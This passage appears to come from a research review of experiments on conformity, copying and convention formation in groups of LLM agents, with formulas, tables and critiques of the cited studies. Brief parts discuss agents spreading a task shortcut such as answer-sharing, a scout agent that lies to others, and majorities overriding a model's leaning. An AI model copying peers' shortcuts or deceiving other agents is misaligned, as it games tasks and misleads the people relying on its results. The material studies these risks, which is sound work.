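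Labels do not always have the same effect, however. Bellina and colleagues found that models conformed less when the other participants were labelled "chatbots", while Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to AI assistants than to unlabelled participants. Soffer and colleagues had told each model that it was itself an AI assistant, which may explain the difference.

Results on dissenters also conflict. One correct dissenter reduced conformity in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, as one does in people. When Soffer and colleagues added group labels, a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority came from the model's group and the dissenter from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. One correct answer among many wrong ones may therefore not reliably reduce conformity.

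### Influence or a shared leaning?

Two agents that end up agreeing may not have influenced each other. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss twelve statements, on subjects from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement), and the researchers measured both opinions after each of five rounds. They then fitted a model that breaks each change of opinion into separate influences. In simplified form, agent i's opinion x_i changes by

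α(x_j − x_i) + β(b − x_i)

The first term is the influence of the other agent's opinion, x_j. The second is the attraction towards b, the position the language model leans towards on that topic regardless of whom it talks to. Two more terms represent a tendency to agree with any statement and the effect of the first opinion voiced. The full model also lets every influence fade over the rounds.

The distinction matters because agents can move closer together without influencing each other. Suppose that two agents start at +2 and −2, that b is 1.5 and β is 0.5, and that neither agent influences the other (α = 0). After one round they are at 1.75 and −0.25. Their disagreement has halved, and an observer might wrongly attribute this to the discussion.

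In all six models, the leaning towards b explained more of the change in opinion than any other single influence. The two more capable models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, gave relatively more weight to the partner's opinion but changed their own opinions least. All six models are small or old, so the proportions may differ in current agents.

The leaning b is a prior that copies of one model will largely share. A group experiment that measures social learning by growing agreement therefore needs a control group whose members cannot read each other's messages.

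### Do agents copy success?

Researchers often build payoff-biased imitation into their simulations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, for example, the simulated users copy each other by the Fermi rule, with a selection strength that the researchers set to 1. Such a simulation can show what payoff-biased imitation would lead to, but not whether language models copy this way.

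*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a more direct test with two invented currencies. The models learned, for instance, that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, which may only mean that people took the larger number. The models still favoured payment in Tenits afterwards, and ChatGPT-4o always inferred that people preferred that currency. The models favoured Tenits less as doing so became more expensive. So they weighed their own payoffs when deciding whether to copy, although they had misread the reason for the choice they were copying.

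The best-documented test of copying when agents can see each other's payoffs is a search game. In 2012, Mason and Watts had groups of 16 people look for the most productive spot on a hidden landscape. The groups did better in networks where information had fewer steps to travel. An earlier simulation had predicted that slower spread would help by keeping the search varied.

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the game with copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 15 rounds, an agent picks a cell on a 101 by 101 grid and receives that cell's payoff, which can be at most 100. It also sees all the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Its task is to maximize its own total payoff. The researchers used the eight networks from the original experiment, in which the average distance between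 two players ranges from 2.2 to 3.9 steps.

They ran 480 games with the basic instructions and another 480 with one extra sentence telling agents to choose their first cell at random. They also ran two Bayesian algorithms, which estimate the landscape from the cells seen so far and balance expected payoff against uncertainty. They compared the agents with the records of the human games only on behaviour, because people had searched different landscapes.

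He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. They then correlated how often individuals copied with how much they earned.

| Players | Copying rate | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average distance between players in the last round (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, random first move | 86% | 0.42 | 2–3 |
| LLM, basic instructions | 77% | 0.25 | 2–3 |
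| Bayesian algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 2–3 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | 10 |

The LLM agents copied more than people did, but their copying was less often associated with high payoffs. He et al. take this as a sign that the agents mostly imitated positions with little regard for the payoffs of those positions.

The data only partly support that reading. The correlation compares frequent copiers with infrequent ones and does not show which neighbour an agent followed. Once a group has gathered in one place, an agent that repeats its own last choice also counts as a copier. This crowding could weaken the correlation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Bayesian players crowded just as closely. The LLM agents also made some use of payoffs. By the last round they averaged 84–91 points with the basic instructions and 93–97 with a random first move, compared with 39–47 for players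 that chose at random throughout.

Without the extra sentence, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so a group of 16 learned the value of one cell when it could have learned 16. This shared prior about where to begin affected payoffs more than the network did. A random first move raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.4 points, while the choice of network made a difference of less than 3. Random first moves also brought back the advantage of short networks, which had not been detectable with the basic instructions.

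Diversity also disappeared quickly. With a random first move, players began about as far apart as people did, but they ended two or three cells from each other, compared with ten for people. Once a group has converged, its members can no longer learn much from each other, and if they have settled on a mediocre spot, they will probably stay there. With the basic instructions, only 25–54% of groups, depending on the difficulty of the landscape, found a cell worth at least 99 points. The figure was 62–76% with a random first move and 91–99% for the Bayesian algorithms.

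### The tournament with language models

Heavy copiers did best in Rendell's tournament, but language models do not seem to benefit from copying in the same way. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) adapted the tournament for three models: Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Ten agents spend 100 rounds choosing among 25 options, each with a fixed average payoff and noisy rewards. In each round, an agent may look at one peer's latest option and payoff before making its own choice. It has 4,096 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for both steps, so thinking about whom to watch leaves fewer tokens for choosing an option.

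Jha and colleagues first checked that observing peers could help, and found that a simple algorithm earned about 0.26 points more per round when it could do so. The language models showed no clear benefit. Compared with solo learners that had used the same number of tokens, groups that could observe peers earned 0.14 points more per round with Qwen, 0.37 more with Ministral and 1.24 less with GPT-OSS. With eight runs per condition, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over all 100 rounds, total reward was 1.5% higher for Qwen, 4.0% higher for Ministral and 20.7% lower for GPT-OSS. Reward per token was 30%, 42% and 52% lower, respectively, but only the drop for GPT-OSS was significant.

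In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, an option that a GPT-OSS agent had copied was better than the best one it had found itself, so poor choices of what to copy were not the problem. This could be due to payoff-biased imitation, but even an agent that watched a random peer would mostly see good options, as in the original tournament.

Jha and colleagues identified two other failures. When agents could see good options, they converged on them and stopped trying the rest, which is the weakness of copying that Rogers described. Agents also sometimes used up their tokens deliberating about whom to observe and had none left to act. Qwen agents completed a choice in 98% of rounds when alone but in only 81% when they could observe others.

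The researchers then tried to fix each failure. Reserving half of the tokens for the choice raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. Forcing GPT-OSS agents to try something new in 15% of their rounds increased the number of options they used. Neither change gave groups that could observe peers a reliable advantage over solo learners. In a version with an unlimited supply of options, however, GPT-OSS agents earned somewhat more when they could observe peers, even though they found fewer options themselves.

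A second experiment was closer to real agents' work. Groups of five agents, built on GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote and revised "skill files", instructions that they consulted when solving tasks, and could copy each other's files. At equal cost, neither model's groups became clearly more accurate than solo learners. The GLM agents improved sooner, and the GPT-OSS agents used a third fewer tokens because they copied files instead of revising their own.

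Copying also made the groups more uniform. By the end, all five files in a GPT-OSS group typically descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five among solo learners. GLM agents that spread four observations over the run finished 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those that made all four early, probably because their peers had produced better files later in the run.

### Conformity and payoffs compared

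The evidence that language models follow majorities is stronger than the evidence that they follow successful peers. In the majority experiments, researchers changed only the peers' answers, so those answers must have caused the shift in the models' responses. The effect appears in many model families, including current commercial ones. In the search game and the tournament, agents could see payoffs, but researchers did not change a peer's payoff while keeping its behaviour the same. Both of these experiments also relied on small or mid-sized open models.

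The tests on commercial models have a different limitation, because they use a single question in a fresh chat. An agent that has worked on a task for hours has a record of its own work in its context, which may make it more resistant to influence from others. It may also have more to gain from copying them.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by showing an agent the logs of two predecessors, only one of which took a shortcut, and swapping the predecessors' scores between runs. The change in how often the agent takes the shortcut would estimate s, the selection strength. Varying how many logs contain the shortcut would show how strongly the number of predecessors who took it influences the agent. Together, the two measurements would give g, the weight on conformity, which determined whether answer-sharing spread in the earlier example. For now, a forecaster can be fairly confident that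 agents will follow several agreeing peers on questions they cannot check. It is much less certain that they would favour a peer because of its higher score.

### Human-like groups with unlike members

Applying models of social learning fitted to human data to LLM agents is risky, even though far more experiments have been done with people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player on a network chooses each round whether to cooperate with its neighbours. A player earns 7 points from a neighbour when both cooperate, 10 when it defects and the neighbour cooperates, and nothing otherwise. The researchers tried nine open models and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average level of cooperation was closest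 to people's.

Cooperation among the agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it did in the human groups. But on a regular grid, the agents cooperated less than people and differed less from one another. People cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. If both distributions were roughly normal, about one person in five would cooperate more than half the time, compared with about one agent in 800. On a more irregular network, the agents varied almost as much as people did.

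The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. A person's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. The agents' curves were often steeper and less regular, and on the grid, their curve after defecting sloped in the opposite direction to the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the group closer to the human data in some respects but did not correct these curves.

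The gap persists in more capable models. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded how 391 people changed their opinions after reading three online comments, then asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to simulate each person. Even when given a person's initial opinion, GPT-5 Mini was typically off by 0.82 points on a five-point scale when simulating their final opinion. The average difference across people was only 0.01 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

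All six models changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. A forecaster working from human data would expect most agents to keep their opinions and a few to change them sharply. Agents like these would instead make many small changes, so a group's opinions could drift far without any single change large enough to notice.

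## Experiments on majority-following in groups

The experiments in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* come closest so far to predicting the behavior of a group of LLM agents from a measured response curve. Each of 50 agents built on the same model supports one of two opinions, such as "coffee" or "tea". At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it the current opinions of the other 49 under random names and in random order, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent does not see its own previous answer and has no memory of earlier steps. The experiments covered nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political.

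A single number, m, describes the state of such a group. It is the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting opinion B, so it is 1 when all support A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when all support B.

### A response curve with two parameters

For almost every model and pair of opinions, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

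The parameter β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability. At β = 1, an unbiased agent's curve is exactly as steep at an even split as the curve for proportional copying. A higher β makes it steeper there, so the agent exaggerates small majorities. At β = 2, an unbiased agent that sees 70% support for A chooses A 83% of the time, much like the moderately strong conformist described earlier.

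The parameter h is the agent's intrinsic bias, which is positive if the agent leans towards A. An agent with h = 0.1 chooses as an unbiased agent would if m were 0.1 higher, which in a group of 50 means two or three more supporters of A. At β = 2, this agent picks A 60% of the time when the group is evenly split.

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others. The formula is the Fermi function again, with the size of the majority in place of the difference in payoffs. Statisticians routinely fit this function to yes-or-no choices whose probability rises with some quantity, so the match with magnets is not very surprising. It is useful, though, because physicists have already worked out what a large group following the formula will do.

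### When a group can stay against its own bias

As before, a large group comes to rest where its response curve crosses the diagonal. In terms of m, this means that

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. At m ≈ 0.97, nearly 99% of agents support A, in line with their bias. At m ≈ −0.93, more than 96% support B. Each agent's bias towards A then offsets only a small part of the majority's influence, so agents still choose B often enough to maintain the majority. The third solution, m ≈ −0.20, is the tipping point. A group with less than 40% support for A moves towards B, and one with more moves towards A. A group that starts at m = −0.9 therefore settles near −0.93, in a metastable state.

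If the bias were stronger, this state would disappear. As h increases, the lower resting point and the tipping point move towards each other until they merge. There the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the line it has to meet, so both have a slope of 1:

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Putting this value of m back into the equation for the resting points gives the largest bias at which a contrary majority can last:

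h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, h_c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. For β = 3, it is about 0.43, so a majority can hold agents against a stronger leaning of their own when they follow the majority more closely. At β = 1 or below, a majority that goes against the agents' own leaning cannot last.

A group outside the boundary may still take a while to return. With β = 2 and h = 0.3, a group that starts at m = −0.9 would need about eleven rounds to reach an even split if all agents updated together. Inside the boundary, any finite group will eventually escape by chance, but in the worked case support for A would first have to rise from about two agents in 50 to about 20.

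### Testing the boundary

The researchers drew 20 pairs of opinions at random for each model and ran each pair ten times, starting with a majority of m = 0.9 against the model's bias. Groups inside the boundary mostly kept the initial majority opinion, and groups outside it moved to the one the model was biased towards.

With the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", for example, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always moved to the first opinion when starting from an even split. Starting from m = −0.4, some runs moved to the second opinion, and from −0.8 virtually all did. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always moved to renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B also had no contrary state on the gender pair, so the outcome depends on both the model and the question.

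More than 60% of the pairs lay inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). These shares depend partly on wording. When the researchers tried five introductions to the list of opinions, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs could cross the boundary.

The design also makes the prediction more likely to succeed. The agents have no memory and see only a list, so they can respond only to that list, and a run of the group is little more than a series of draws from P(m). The prediction could still have failed if the formula had fitted badly, if the order of the list had mattered a great deal, or if 50 agents had been too few for a theory of large groups, but none of these problems was serious. The experiment confirms that one can calculate a group's behaviour from a response curve when the curve captures everything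 that affects the agents' choices, though it doesn't show that agents at work have such a curve.

The runs that start from an imposed majority also don't show how often a contrary majority would arise unaided. Suppose 50 agents with β = 2 and h = 0.1 make their first choices independently and pick A 60% of the time, as they would when facing an even split. Support for A will start below the tipping point, with fewer than 20 agents choosing it, in only about one in a thousand groups. In groups of ten, this will happen about 5% of the time. Large groups of identical agents are therefore unlikely to get trapped by chance alone. The first majority more probably comes from something else, such as old entries in a shared file or agents built on another model.

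### Tipping points as a test

The theory also predicts how a group responds to members that never change their opinion. These agents don't follow the response curve, but the others count them, so they shift the m the others see. In the worked case, adding about six agents that always support A to the 50 would be enough to remove the contrary state and return the group to its own leaning. Moving the group from A to B would take about 14 fixed supporters of B. Between these two thresholds, the majority depends on where the group was before, which physicists call hysteresis.

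To test this, the researchers gradually changed how many fixed agents there were and which opinion they supported, going from 30 supporting B to 30 supporting A and back. They recorded the point at which the majority of ordinary agents switched opinion each way. Individual measurements scattered around the predicted thresholds, but their averages followed the predictions closely. For some pairs of opinions, the threshold was below 10% of the group.

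The measured thresholds may have been distorted because the group had only 50 steps to adjust after each change. If each step updated one agent, as in the other runs, each agent answered only about once on average before the researchers started measuring. A group that lags behind the changes will seem to tip later than it would if it had time to settle.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the fixed agents after the majority had shifted. The group returned to its original opinion on the energy pair, which lies outside the boundary, even though fixed agents had outnumbered ordinary ones 225 to 50. But it kept its new opinion on the gender pair, so a developer may need to do more than remove the cause to get a group out of an unwanted state.

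Influence between agents does not produce a tipping point by itself. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used a linear rule to update agents' beliefs. As the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%, the average opinion of the other agents shifted smoothly in every model, which follows mathematically from the linear rule. To forecast a sudden change, one has to know the shape of the response curve as well as whether agents influence each other.

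### What the opinion experiments leave out

In these experiments, "misaligned" means only that a group holds the opinion opposite to the one it would have reached from an even split. For example, a group that leans towards pizza but settles on pasta is misaligned. The researchers did not test whether groups take harmful actions, and a developer might prefer the opinion that the model leans against. The results show that a majority can override a model's leaning. Testing whether it can also override safety training would require repeating the experiments with actions the model normally refuses.

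The agents also have no task and nothing to gain or lose. In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo describes the setting as "deliberately minimal" and expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents benefit from making the same choice, but rewards would discourage agents from following the majority when they benefit from choosing differently, such as when a server slows down as more agents use it.

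Memory could affect both how quickly a group settles and where it settles. If agents sometimes keep their previous opinion and otherwise follow the same majority-following curve, the group would take longer to settle but end up in the same place. If they defend their previous work more strongly against some options than others, where the group settles would change too.

The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that allowed it and set it to minimal in GPT-5 mini. Reasoning usually makes models less likely to follow their peers, so the measured values of β may be higher than those of working agents.

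Finally, every agent saw the whole group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) examines when a single average agent can stand in for all the agents in a simulation. If everyone sees the same overall figure, the error from this substitution shrinks as the group grows. If agents see only their own community or neighbours, some of the error can remain however large the group is.

Suppose, for example, that agents have β = 2 and no bias, and that half of them see m = 0.9 while the other half see m = −0.1. Using the average, m = 0.4, would give a forecast of 83% choosing A. Only 69% would choose it, because agents who see a near-unanimous majority are already so likely to follow it that a larger majority would add little.

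### How large a group can agree?

Since the formula depends on shares, a 70% majority would have the same influence in a group of any size if β were constant. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) found that β fell as groups grew for most models. The study tested ten older models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Agents chose between two arbitrary letters, which were swapped at random to cancel any bias. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024 and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026.

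They also calculated how strong the pull toward the majority, β, must be for a group to agree completely. When everyone supports A, an unbiased agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If β falls as the group grows, it eventually meets the rising threshold at a critical group size. Above that size, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially.

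De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. More capable models generally had larger critical sizes.

These figures are limits on unanimity. A group of 1,000 unbiased agents with β = 2 is far beyond its critical size, but about 98% of its members would still settle on the same option. For a developer worried about a harmful practice, that is almost as bad as full agreement. The majority disappears only if β drops below 1, which did happen in large groups of some weaker models. The study also shows a group of 150 Llama agents breaking up into smaller, stable groups, but only because the simulation split them by opinion whenever they failed to agree.

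In the later experiments with opinion pairs, β stayed about the same or rose for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, so the claim that β falls with size does not hold in general. The intrinsic bias also became weaker. A higher β and a weaker bias both make a contrary majority more likely to last. The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because newer models are better at reading long lists, or because agents treat meaningful opinions differently from arbitrary letters. In either case, size alone does not reliably prevent majority-following.

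### Debates with a task

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) applies a similar theory to debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In this version, the pull on an agent increases with the number of peers it can see and decreases with noise. The main source of noise is the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next words. The theory predicts that a small initial bias will grow into a consensus once the pull from peers is strong enough relative to the noise.

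Okawa tested this on work closer to what deployed agents might do. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios. In the other, six copies of one model judged pairs of AI-written answers. At low temperatures, the agents' initial leanings became a consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolio agents settled on American shares, and GPT-3.5 agents settled on answers written by GPT-3.5. Performance suffered in both tasks. At higher temperatures, the groups were less likely to amplify their initial biases.

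The experiments on opinion pairs and on critical group size found almost no effect of temperature, though the opinion-pair experiments only covered settings from 0.1 to 0.5. The difference may arise because those experiments shuffled the list of peers each time, so an agent's answer could vary with the order of the list even if the model always picked its most likely word. If so, a measured β partly reflects variation in what the agent is shown, and a developer could not reliably weaken a consensus by raising the temperature.

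Okawa also tested the model on groups that had not been used to fit it. Okawa estimated the pull and bias of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and a DeepSeek model from groups of three identical agents, then predicted how a group with one agent of each kind would behave. The results closely matched the prediction. As Okawa varied an artificial bias, the final m ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed group, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform ones. The mixed group amplifies bias less because averaging different response curves produces a gentler curve.

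In the experiments with opinion pairs, h was positively correlated between most models, and most strongly within the same family. Agents from several companies may therefore share a bias, which could make mixing models less helpful.

### Cascades among song recommenders

The experiments described so far let agents revise their choices, but on many shared media, old choices remain visible and later ones add to them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by adapting Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from parallel websites. Some of the sites showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

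In the new version, agents chose among 48 AI-generated songs. Each agent read the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers gave agents different ages, countries and musical tastes, and ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, they saw how many recommendations each song had received. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the songs also appeared in order of popularity.

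All the worlds of a given model used the same songs and procedure, so differences between them show how much the outcome depends on chance early choices. Under strong influence, a song's share of recommendations typically differed by 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1%. Between two groups of agents that saw no counts, the difference was 0.3 points.

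Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of which songs would become popular in the influence worlds. The first was a song's popularity among agents that saw no counts, which they call intrinsic appeal. The second used the choices of the first 30 agents in a world to predict those of all later agents in it. The table gives the correlations.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
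|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the final ranking, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered. With GPT-5, the first 30 agents' choices and the songs' appeal both predicted the final ranking well. Part of the correlation with the first 30 agents must come from appeal, since appealing songs attract early and late agents alike, but this cannot explain why the early choices predicted the ranking so much better than appeal did for Gemma.

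The human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, downloads followed the songs' appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among LLM agents, the change varied between models and worlds and averaged close to zero under strong influence. This lack of consistent correction is worrying for weaker models, whose rankings had little to do with appeal, but matters less for models such as GPT-5, which followed appeal closely throughout.

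The researchers' main measure was how far popularity departed from independent choices. LLM groups averaged about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The comparison is rough, because people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Models also differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as much as people did. Three reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, varied slightly less between worlds than people did.

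Models that scored higher on a general capability index departed less from their independent choices, with a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence. But Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, report the opposite for credit decisions. Four agents with different roles assessed the same loan application in turn, each reading the earlier assessments. Groups using small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Groups using models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors.

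The two results may be compatible. Bajaj and colleagues tested only older models without built-in reasoning, so their larger models are not necessarily comparable to the most capable ones in the song experiment. Their agents also read arguments, which larger models may write more persuasively, while the song recommenders saw only numbers. High agreement could also partly reflect a shared prior, since copies of a larger model may judge an application more consistently even without seeing each other's views. But the agents clearly influenced each other to some extent, because changing the order of the roles changed the 70-billion-parameter groups' approval rates by at least 14 percentage points. Order had no effect when agents voted independently and a judge combined their votes.

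### One member's private fact

In many real decisions, one agent knows something that the others don't. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of it. Four copies of a Claude model discuss two options, such as two job candidates or properties, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the worse option, but private facts held by individual members show that the other is better. To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its own information matters, and the others have to let that information overturn an apparent consensus.

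Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, while the other models' groups did so in 17–36%. If four agents tossed coins, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so discussion helped most of these other groups little and seems to have harmed some. The decisions themselves were easy, since a single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

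The group scores do not show where the discussions failed. Agents may have kept private facts to themselves, as people often do in such tests, or the group may have ignored the facts they mentioned. Only the second failure is conformity to a majority. Researchers could separate the two by automatically posting every private fact to the group before the vote.

Agents that are more willing to believe a lone dissenter could be misled when the dissenter is wrong or dishonest. In a related test by Anthropic, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was also the best at using a lone member's evidence, and its ability to discount an unreliable source shows that it was not simply more trusting than the others.

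The β–h model counts how many agents support each option but has no term for the reasons they give, so it predicts the same response to a decisive fact as to a groundless objection. If agents become better at distinguishing the two, response curves measured by showing agents only lists of opinions will less accurately predict the behavior of groups whose members can give reasons.

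## Experiments on how groups settle on a convention

The agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* could see every other agent's opinion and gained nothing by agreeing. In the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form, an agent earns points by agreeing with one partner at a time and never sees the rest of the group. Each interaction has five steps:

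1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of permitted words and a record of its last few interactions, which shows what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time.
4. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its memory and drops the oldest entry once the memory is full.

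The instructions describe a game with one partner, so nothing encourages an agent to seek agreement across a group. Any word would work equally well. If the whole group still ends up using the same word, it has formed an arbitrary, self-perpetuating convention, much as Lewis described.

### Agreement without an overview

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, which chose from ten letters and had a memory of five interactions. They used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most early interactions failed, but then one letter quickly displaced the others. Within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each, groups of every model except the oldest, Llama 2, had agreed on a letter. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

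The researchers compared these groups with the minimal naming game, a model that physicists published in 2006. Each of its simple agents keeps a list of words. Agents interact in pairs, and one says a word from its list. If the listener also has that word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. This model reproduced the rise in the LLM groups' success rate well. A theory built without data on language models therefore correctly predicted that the groups would converge and roughly how fast.

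The minimal naming game was less successful at predicting which letter the LLM groups would converge on. In the game, all ten letters are equally likely to win, but the groups chose some much more often than others.

### A preference that appears only in play

A shared prior sometimes explains which convention a group settles on. When agents could choose from the full alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked "A" on their first move, and the groups always settled on "A". But when they chose from ten letters that excluded "A", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, and their groups still favoured certain letters.

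To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured how Llama 3.1 70B responded to different histories. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent's history (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Q, M | 95.1% |
| M, Q | 0.5% |
| Q, Q | 0.3% |
| M, M | 99.0% |
| Q, M, then M, Q | 54.9% |
| M, Q, then Q, M | 84.8% |

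A new agent has no clear preference, but after one interaction it nearly always plays whatever its partner just played. The last two rows show the same history with Q and M swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would choose M 45.1% of the time in the last row, but the agent chose it 84.8% of the time. Averaged over all eight likely histories of two interactions, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. As more agents play M, the others encounter it more often in successful interactions, and M's lead grows.

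Testing a new agent cannot reveal this preference, because it depends on a history that the agent does not yet have.

### From measured choices to a forecast

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; Flint is the Ashery of the earlier study), a later paper by the same three researchers and Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, measures how agents respond to every possible history. The agents choose between two words and remember up to five interactions. Each interaction has four possible results, so an agent's memory can be in 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states.

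For each state, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two words as the next piece of text. The resulting list of 1,365 probabilities can stand in for the model. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the list, draws a word with the listed probability and updates its memory. The researchers can then simulate thousands of agents many times without running the language model again.

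For very large groups, an equation can replace the simulation. If x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave state k when they interact. The sum counts agents that enter state k. P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose that agents remember only their latest interaction and respond as Llama 3.1 does in the table above. If a share p of choices are M, random pairing produces the memory "M, M" with probability p², "Q, Q" with probability (1−p)², and each of the two mixed memories with probability p(1−p). Multiplying each probability by the chance of choosing M next gives the new share:

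p′ = 0.990p² + (0.951 + 0.005)·p(1−p) + 0.003(1−p)²

An agent that always repeated its partner's last letter would be a proportional copier. The formula would reduce to p′ = p, and only chance would decide the winner. The measured agents are close to this, but after a mismatch, those that played M switch to Q 99.5% of the time, while those that played Q switch to M only 95.1%. An evenly split group therefore moves to 48.7% M, and M's share keeps falling until it reaches about 6%.

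Yet with a memory of five interactions, groups of this model favour M. A prediction based only on the model's response to the latest interaction would have been wrong.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, checked the method against the language models. For 64 memory states of Microsoft's Phi-4, they compared the listed probabilities with the model's word choices in 1,000 written answers per state. The difference was significant at the 5% level in four states, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran actual groups of LLM agents for three combinations of model and word pair. Across a range of group sizes, each word won about as often as in the simulations. However, with only 20 or 50 runs per size, this comparison could have missed differences of several percentage points.

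As in the opinion experiments, these agents had almost no information that the researchers hadn't measured, so accurate predictions were much more likely than they would be in a real deployment.

### Biases amplified, created and reversed

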